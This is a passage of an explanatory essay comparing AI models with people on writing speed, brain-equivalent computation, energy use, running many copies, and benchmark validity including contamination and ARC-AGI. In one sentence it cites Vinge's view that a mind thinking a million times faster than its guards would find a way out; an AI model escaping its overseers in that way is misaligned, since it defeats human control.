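Memory widens the gap. To write one token, V4-Pro needs 49 billion weights, which take up about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, fetching them takes 5 milliseconds, so the model can't write more than 200 tokens a second however quickly the chip calculates. When reading a long prompt, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token that needs it, so the limit is the arithmetic instead. Each token takes about 100 billion FLOP, so a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second could read at most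 about 10,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a novel of 100,000 words would take 13 seconds, compared with nearly seven hours for a person reading at 250 words a minute.

A model can read thousands of times faster than a person, especially when it runs on several chips, but it rarely writes that much faster.

Operators serve many people at once in the same way. They process a batch of replies together, so each weight they fetch serves the whole batch. Larger batches raise the total output per second but can slow each reply. Hardware companies have also begun to use separate machines for reading prompts and writing replies. Amazon's new system reads prompts on its ordinary chip and writes replies on one with very fast built-in memory, and in December Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia.

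### Typing, talking and ten bits a second

The AI researcher Andrew Ng calculates in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* that reading 250 words a minute is equivalent to about 6 tokens a second. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, and a recommended rate for narration is 160 words a minute.

| Source of the speed | Tokens per second | Time per token | Compared with the typist |
|---|---|---|---|
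| Typist, 120 words a minute | 2.7 | 375 ms | 1 |
| Narrator, 160 words a minute | 3.6 | 281 ms | 1.3 |
| Reader, 250 words a minute | 5.6 | 180 ms | 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 12 ms | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | 750 | 1.3 ms | 280 |
| Ergo on Amazon's new system | 2,200 | 0.45 ms | 830 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 6,400 |

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people don't think much faster than they speak or type, so fingers and tongues aren't what limits them. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second whatever the task. A typist who types ten characters a second produces about ten bits a second, by Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character of English. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random.

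Other tasks that don't depend on the hands give similar figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder memorised the cube, which has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. Someone else memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. Twenty Questions gives a rough figure for thought alone. A player thinks of something within a few seconds. If 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, the player picked one of about a million things, which is 20 bits.

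Zheng and Meister's table also includes higher rates: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. Their figure of "about 10" is therefore a rough order of magnitude. A factor of four matters little when they are trying to explain why the eyes take in a hundred million times more information than behaviour uses, but it matters more when comparing a person with a model that writes 31 times faster than a typist.

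Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a "vastly higher" rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. That assumes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, checked ten times a second. But most of those positions are not separate decisions, since someone who decides to cross a room doesn't choose the angle of each ankle.

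The 10-bit figure also measures only output. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measurements count only differences that change the result of a task, and leave open whether a faster stream of plans or ideas runs inside the head. Suppose a person thinks for a minute about a question with four possible answers and then picks one. The choice is worth 2 bits, or about 0.03 bits a second, even though the person spent the whole minute thinking.

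### What does a token correspond to in thought?

The same problem affects a model that writes 60,000 tokens of notes before choosing among the four answers, because its choice also carries 2 bits. Counting the tokens instead would make the model look extremely fast, but to treat that count as a measure of thinking speed, we would need to know how much thinking a token represents.

V4-Pro does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the token is "the" or the decisive step in a proof. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can benefit from repeating "Let me think", so a token with almost no content can still give the model useful time to compute. People don't spread their thinking evenly across their words. A chess player may spend 20 minutes on a position and then name a single move, and a person can see that a plan won't work before putting the reason into words.

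The number of tokens also depends on how wordy the notes are. Gwern thinks developers could compress them a great deal. If a new model reached the same conclusions in half as many tokens, it would finish its reasoning in half the time at the same generation speed.

A token is therefore a good unit for comparing writing speeds but a poor one for comparing thought. Erdil goes further and denies that models in 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense, partly because of an estimate of the brain's computing power. One reader objected that whenever a computer can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. A reply gave chess as a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only with vastly more time. People tend to notice such systems only once they are both good and fast, so good systems seem always to be fast.

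### From tokens to finished work

A model that generates text quickly can still be slow to answer if it thinks first. Artificial Analysis gave these figures for Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October, for an answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words. The last column is the model's score on the general index.

| Thinking setting | Tokens per second | Time to complete the answer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
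| Low | 80 | 11 seconds | 35 |
| Medium | 79 | 19 seconds | 48 |
| High | 80 | 37 seconds | 52 |
| Extra high | 85 | 127 seconds | 57 |
| Maximum | 97 | 649 seconds | 58 |

At the maximum setting, the model takes 644 seconds to begin its answer and about 5 seconds to write it. Over the full 649 seconds, it averages about 35 words a minute. A typist who already knew what to say could type the answer in just over three minutes, but working out what to say could take days if the question were hard.

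A model that generates tokens faster can take longer to finish. At its maximum setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 234 tokens a second and took 329 seconds to finish. GPT-6 Astra at its high setting wrote only 62 tokens a second but finished in 46 seconds. It also scored higher on the index, with 55 compared with Haiku's 36.

Larger tasks take longer still. By 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed an average time of 41.5 minutes per index task for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. This figure is the number of tokens divided by the output speed, so it excludes time spent waiting for other programs.

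That waiting can matter more than the writing. Suppose a programmer has to fix a fault in an app and have a colleague review the change. A model gets the same job, but its first attempt fails and it has to try again. Altogether it generates about 100,000 tokens and runs a three-minute set of tests six times, while the person runs the tests twice. With invented but plausible times, the job might go like this:

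| Step | Person | Model at 80 tokens a second | Model at 800 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | 90 min | 21 min | 2 min |
| Running tests | 6 min | 18 min | 18 min |
| Review by a colleague | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| **Total** | **116 min** | **59 min** | **40 min** |

The slower model generates tokens 30 times as fast as a good typist but finishes the job only twice as fast as the programmer. Generating tokens ten times faster would make it only about three times as fast as the programmer, because the tests and review take 38 minutes however fast the model writes. Getting the fix right the first time would save more time than a faster chip could.

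Direct comparisons of agents and people are harder to interpret. According to Computertrends, Amazon's agents took about a week to do chip-design work that had taken engineers months, and their circuit was almost 30 per cent more energy-efficient. If "months" means three, the agents were about 13 times faster. But they ran hundreds of experiments at the same time, so much of the gain came from working in parallel.

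In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gave agents and human experts the same machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents reached a modest result faster than the people, but reached a very good one more slowly or not at all, so a comparison of speed needs a stated standard of quality. This still applies even though today's agents can keep making progress for much longer than those could. METR's better-known "time horizons" measure the length of task that a model can complete, based on the time people need for it, rather than how fast the model works.

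### What is speed worth?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that he distinguished it from a large group of cooperating minds and from a mind that thinks better than people do. His simplest example is a computer simulation of a whole human brain. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that a simulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed are equivalent to 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, which is enough time to write a thesis.

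The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, although a fall from table height would seem to last only a little over an hour.

Bostrom's example assumes a mind as good as a human one. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had considered speed without that assumption. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called fast human-level thought "weak superhumanity". He thought it would still be formidable, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would surely find a way out. But he expected "strong superhumanity" to involve more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast, would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

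The results for Opus 5.5 fall between Bostrom's scholar and Vinge's dog. Moving from the low to the extra high setting took about 12 times as long and raised its score from 35 to 57. Another fivefold increase in time added one point. Extra time lets a model use more of the ability it has, but eventually stops helping, and a faster chip would only get the same model to that point sooner.

Gwern suggests that running ten copies of a fast model and picking the best answer is another way to turn speed into quality. He thinks this could match a model ten times as large. It works only if at least one copy finds a good answer and there is a way to identify it, such as a proof checker in mathematics.

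Speed matters most where being first decides the outcome. As Gwern notes, a trading firm that is a nanosecond faster than its rivals may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors without any insight into its opponent, because it can see which shape the opponent is forming.

Most work involves waiting for something other than thought. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose view *Superintelligence 6* summarises, expects faster thinking to add little to the pace of progress because slower processes soon hold it up. The effect is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

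1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, a project that is half thinking finishes about twice as fast, and one that is 99 per cent thinking finishes about 99 times as fast. Mathematics can come close to the second case, especially when a computer checks the proof. Kelly's objection is much stronger for medicine. If a drug takes one year to design and nine to test, designing it almost instantly shortens the project from ten years to nine. Better thinking might also shorten a trial or avoid a failed one, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, wait for the drug to act and get a regulator's approval.

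## What does comparing computer hardware with the brain show?

Ege Erdil's doubt that models think faster than people rests partly on an estimate that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, also does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the estimate is right, one chip that sold for around $30,000 has about as much computing power as a human brain. But nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so the comparison depends heavily on how people estimate the figure.

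### Putting a number on the brain

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might do the things people do. Carlsmith, who isn't a neuroscientist, consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for an amount of computation enough to do any mental task a brain can do, not how much computation a brain does. He compares this to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

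Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. The calculation goes like this:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
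3. A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the details matter.
4. Multiplying these gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and 10 FLOP per spike, the estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If every neuron fired a hundred times a second, as unusually fast ones do, the estimate would be at least a hundred times higher.

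This count leaves out slower chemical signals, electric fields and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith thinks these may be important but would add little computation, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. A more serious challenge to the count comes from a neural network that other researchers trained to imitate a single neuron in detail. Modelling a whole brain this way could take 10²¹ FLOP/s. But modelling every part in detail can greatly overestimate the computation needed. For example, simulating the physics of each transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more computation than the calculator's sums do.

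A second method estimates the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that imitating all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also from 1998, he predicted that cheap machines would have that much computing power in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware, since a good graphics card for a home computer now does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

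However, the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adapting to the light. Neural networks that better predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, though they may use more computation than necessary.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from image recognition. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Using figures he describes as "very made-up", Carlsmith assumed that a person uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex for this task, and that the network would need 100 times as much computation to be as good as a person in every respect. The visual cortex has between 1 and 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so on these assumptions the whole brain comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

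Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could therefore do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if it erased one bit per FLOP, or about 10²¹ if it erased eight. The limit isn't strict, because a machine can in theory compute while erasing very few bits. But several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that matching the brain would take far less computing power than this.

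The last method uses the speed at which the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike arriving at a synapse as a message between two points in a supercomputer's network, and estimates that the brain handles between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ of these a second. Supercomputers typically do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each message they can handle per second, so a similarly balanced brain would do between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts values this as a fairly independent check on the other estimates, but it is less independent of Carlsmith's main method than it appears, because both count spikes at synapses and an error in the firing rate would affect both.

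| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Moravec's retina, with a range of scaling factors | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Function | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Function | Image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | 20 watts | Up to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Messages in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
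| Communication | A comparison with one 2017 Nvidia chip | 10¹⁴ or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are one careful person's judgements, and the experts disagreed with one another. An H100 has the power of a hundred brains if 10¹³ is enough, but only a hundredth of the power of one brain if it takes 10¹⁷.

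### Ten thousand tokens a second

V4-Pro uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could produce 10,000 tokens a second if it wasted no operations, about 3,700 times as many as a very good typist. To match the typist's pace, V4-Pro would need only 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

By this count, the model writes using a few ten-thousandths of the brain's computing power. One explanation is that the brain's figure also covers seeing, moving and learning all day, which V4-Pro doesn't do. Another is that a computer could do the brain's work with much less than 10¹⁵ operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate is compatible with both, because he looked for an amount that would be enough, not the minimum.

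Real machines also leave most of their arithmetic capacity unused when they write a single reply. On the chip in the earlier example, memory limits V4-Pro to 200 tokens a second, which leaves 98 per cent of that capacity unused. The chip could use all of it by applying each weight it fetched to 50 tokens. But each token uses only about 3 per cent of the weights, so an operator would have to run about 1,600 replies at once for the average weight to be applied to 50 tokens.

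Even then, the chip has to fetch stored results about the earlier text of every reply. V4-Pro's weights also need about ten times the memory of an H100, so operators have to spread the model over many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for each other's results. Training is easier to organise, but large runs typically get only 30 to 50 per cent of the rated speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index the group introduced in November 2026, which rates hardware for running models by its memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

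### Weights, synapses and watts

People also compare V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights with the brain's synapses, which are 60 to 600 times as numerous. Both are connections that change during learning. However, most of V4-Pro's weights are 4-bit numbers that stay fixed after training, while a synapse keeps changing and its effect depends on exactly when spikes arrive. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so many synapses may have little to do with anything a language model does. Bojie Li's tests showed that even among models, the number of weights isn't a reliable guide to reasoning.

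Moravec assumed that a synapse stores about one byte, which gives the brain 100 terabytes of memory. He noticed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction they could do in a second, and that his estimates for the brain had the same ratio. AI chips have far less memory for their speed. An H100 matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, but its 80 gigabytes of memory are less than a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

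The brain seems to be more energy-efficient than AI chips. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their power use at over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with the brain's 20 watts. If an H100 and the brain both do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain is about 33 times as efficient.

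Counting energy per token reverses the result. If V4-Pro runs at a tenth of the chips' rated speed, each H100 equivalent produces 1,000 tokens a second, at 0.67 joules per token. A typist's brain uses about 7.4 joules in the time it takes to type one token. But a model that writes 60,000 tokens of notes before it answers uses 40,000 joules, as much as a brain uses in 33 minutes. Many people would answer in less time than that, and their brains would use less energy than the model.

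Neither figure includes the energy used for learning. V4-Pro's training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 per cent of the rated speed and 670 watts per chip, that would be about 4.6 gigawatt-hours, as much as 1,300 brains use from birth to the age of 20. The training estimate leaves out failed experiments and other development work, and the figure for people leaves out their bodies, schools and teachers. Each new person also has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas developers can train a program once and give every customer a trained copy, as Moravec pointed out in 1998.

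### All the chips and all the brains

If each human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion brains total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the figure Erdil uses in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 total 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, about 1/530 of that.

The gap is closing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million H100 equivalents were new that year. According to Epoch AI, the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, the stock would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, or one two-hundredth of the total for brains.

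Matching all human brains with chips that use 670 watts each would take about 5.3 terawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, and the brains use 0.16 terawatts. More efficient chips would reduce the requirement, but the growth of the past two years can't simply continue until chips match brains.

The chips of January 2026 match about 15 million people in FLOP/s, but counting how many models they could run gives a much larger number. At 10¹¹ FLOP per token and a tenth of their rated speed, they could produce 15 billion V4-Pro tokens a second. That is enough for 300 million simultaneous replies at 50 tokens a second each, or the output of about 5.6 billion very good typists. The true number of replies is probably lower because companies also use these chips for training and other kinds of AI, and long conversations take up a lot of memory. The estimate is also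 uncertain because the closed laboratories don't publish how much computation their models need per token.

### A million copies and a million people

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Claude could complete most of a task from a short instruction for 26 per cent of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from under 1 per cent in February, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. If each agent were as capable as a good researcher, one would expect them to be doing nearly all of the company's research.

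Adding copies of a model doesn't help as much as adding people, partly because the copies make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 are copies of a model that learned the same wrong fact, they will mostly give the same wrong answer. Their answers can still differ, because the software picks tokens at random and each copy can have a different prompt. Voting can therefore remove occasional errors, but not an error that the weights make likely every time.

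The loss is easy to calculate when the copies are estimating a quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest. If any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A million copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are together only about as accurate as ten independent forecasters. People who went to the same schools and read the same newspapers share errors too, so a million of them are also less accurate than a million independent forecasters would be. But people have had different experiences, and some, such as wheat farmers, have first-hand knowledge that others lack.

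Copies also have to tell each other what they have found. V4-Pro's context window holds a million tokens, so if each of a million copies sent a single token to all the others, the messages would fill every copy's window. Large groups of agents therefore need summaries and some kind of hierarchy, as large companies do, and can lose important details as information moves up. Copies need to explain less to each other than employees do, though, because they start with the same knowledge.

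How much it helps to run many copies of a model depends on the task. The search that improved the minimum for the Riemann hypothesis was easy to divide among copies of Claude, because they could run their numerical checks separately. A hundred-step proof in which each step depends on the result of the previous one is much harder to divide. A million copies could try a million versions of the first step, but they couldn't begin the second until one of them had succeeded.

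### What hardware can't tell us about ability

When Carlsmith published his report, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times his estimate for a brain. But nobody had software that could make it hold a sensible conversation for an hour, let alone do the work of 400 people. Carlsmith warned that creating such software might be extremely hard even with computers powerful enough to run it.

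Developers produce machine learning software by training it, so the computation needed for training matters too. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years. V4-Pro's training took about 16 times as much, and also used vastly more text than a person takes in. If the brain instead performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, V4-Pro's training took only about a sixth of the computation a brain would do in 20 years. On either estimate, the model and the person ended up with very different abilities, which no one would have predicted from the totals.

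The amount of computation a given ability requires isn't fixed either. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, with 44 times less training computation. By the usual rule of thumb, hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so training a network to that accuracy became almost 500 times cheaper, with better chips accounting for the smaller part.

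Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar estimate for language models. Old tests are too easy for new models and new tests too hard for old ones, so the researchers combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

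*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability improves with extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the method. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take under 5 × 10²² FLOP in three years.

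The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for a little over half of the improvement. But the sixfold estimate is very uncertain, because the value of *k* comes from only three families of models. Depending on the family, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. "Method" also includes the training data, so some of what Ho and colleagues count as better algorithms may be better text, as Patel would expect. Their result covers only the compute needed to train a model, so it doesn't show how much less compute is needed to run one.

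Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that methods matter even more. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 were ahead of all other models when they came out. Some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude Sonnet models, like GPT-4o and o1, differed in ability although they predicted text almost equally well. But reinforcement learning also takes computation, as does the thinking it teaches models to do.

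This matters for laws that use computation as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, argues that such a threshold can miss very capable models. Since June Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵, about the amount used to train V4-Pro. If the computation needed to reach a given capability really falls sixfold a year, a model as capable as one at the new threshold could be trained with less than that amount within months.

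Hardware still matters even as algorithms improve. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them out, and a laboratory with more chips can try more of them.

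## Do knowledge, speed and scale add up to a measure of general capability?

Nobody can work out what a model can do from its size, its speed or the computation used to train it, so developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are exams that people normally sit, and others consist of programming jobs, puzzles or simulated office work. A score shows how the model did on those tasks, but whether it also shows anything about "reasoning" or "general intelligence" depends on how closely the tasks are tied to that ability.

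Psychologists call this tie construct validity, and they have studied it since the 1950s because nobody can measure intelligence or personality directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Scores on one test of mathematical reasoning should correlate with scores on other tests of it, and less strongly with scores on tests of something else. If a maths test correlated as strongly with a spelling test as with other maths tests, it would probably be measuring something broader than maths, such as schooling.

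### How often benchmarks pass

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. A third compared the models with people, and 16 per cent used statistics to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review left out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences.

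Small choices in a test's design can change what it measures. Many developers report scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

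### Questions a model has already seen

A model that has trained on a test's questions and answers may simply recall them, since its weights have ample room for a whole test. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and gets a share *a* of the other questions right, its score is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a model has memorised a quarter of the answers to a test, it scores 70 per cent instead of the 60 per cent it would otherwise get. Researchers call this contamination, and Bean and colleagues think it can easily happen to developers acting in good faith, because people copy test questions all over the web. They recommend keeping some questions secret. They also suggest putting a unique string of characters in the published ones, so that developers can find any document that contains the test and remove it from their training data.

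Even a secret benchmark can be contaminated, though more slowly. When many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise their scores, including those that help with nothing else.

One way to detect memorised answers is to change the questions. Researchers have done this twice with GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent, and it tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the original problems. It hardly fell for the best models of the time. Later that year a team at Apple added an irrelevant detail to each problem, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. Some models then subtracted the five kiwis,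 and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe the models of late 2026.

Exams for people also have another weakness when a model takes them. A medical exam can ask for the usual dose of a drug because a student who remembers it has nearly always spent years in lectures and on wards. The examiners never test most of what the student learned there. They infer it from the answers, because recall and skill go together in people. A model may have learned the dose from a sentence repeated on thousands of web pages. It may well have the other skills too, but the examiners' usual reason for assuming so no longer applies. The biography experiments showed how large the gap between recall and skill can be in a model, since some models could complete every sentence about a person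 and still fail simple questions about them.

### Counting how fast a learner learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed in 2019 that tests of intelligence should stop rewarding knowledge altogether. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Very roughly, his formula averages this quantity over many tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

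If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A program that has stored every position scores low, because its experience is enormous and it hardly has to generalise.

Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test taker must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles use the same rule, so remembering old ones doesn't help much. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles and about five minutes for the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2.

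ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a human baseline, so it directly measures how much experience the player uses. At launch, staff at the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, expected this measure to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games.

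ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its maximum thinking setting, needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact shorthand it made up for each game, listing where the objects were and which moves to make, in order. The model could not have memorised the answers to these games, because ARC Prize keeps them private. The result is good evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience.

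The scores also show that knowledge, speed and scale predict little. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which trained on 45 trillion tokens, scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, which writes more than twice as fast as Opus 5.5, scored 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. V4-Pro has 21,000 times as many weights as a 76-million-weight model that, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

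But counting moves covers only part of Chollet's formula. The denominator should also include everything the learner had learned before the game, which for GPT-6 Astra means its whole training. If its corpus was anything like V4-Pro's, it almost certainly trained on thousands of times more text than a person encounters. Its training may also have included many practice games, since developers can generate those easily. Human players had years of everyday experience, and perhaps a lot of practice with video games. ARC Prize tries to equalise this by using only very basic ideas in its games, such as objects and counting, but a player who has practised on similar games still has an advantage. So GPT-6 Astra learns a new game about as efficiently as a person does, but the learning that made this possible may have been very inefficient.

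### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked which abilities make people's intelligence general. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they derived ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, seeing, hearing, and speed.

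"A Definition of AGI" proposes a measure of general capability on which a model with perfect general knowledge and unbeatable speed, but no other abilities, would score 20 per cent. Model size earns no points. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got no marks for storing long-term memories, because its weights don't change when people use it.

Whether the ten numbers should be averaged is a separate matter. Suppose one model scores 60 per cent on every ability, and another scores 100 per cent on six of them and zero on the rest. Both average 60 per cent, but a person with the second profile would need constant help. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a family of averages:

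AGI*ₚ* = ((*a*₁*ᵖ* + *a*₂*ᵖ* + … + *a*ₙ*ᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

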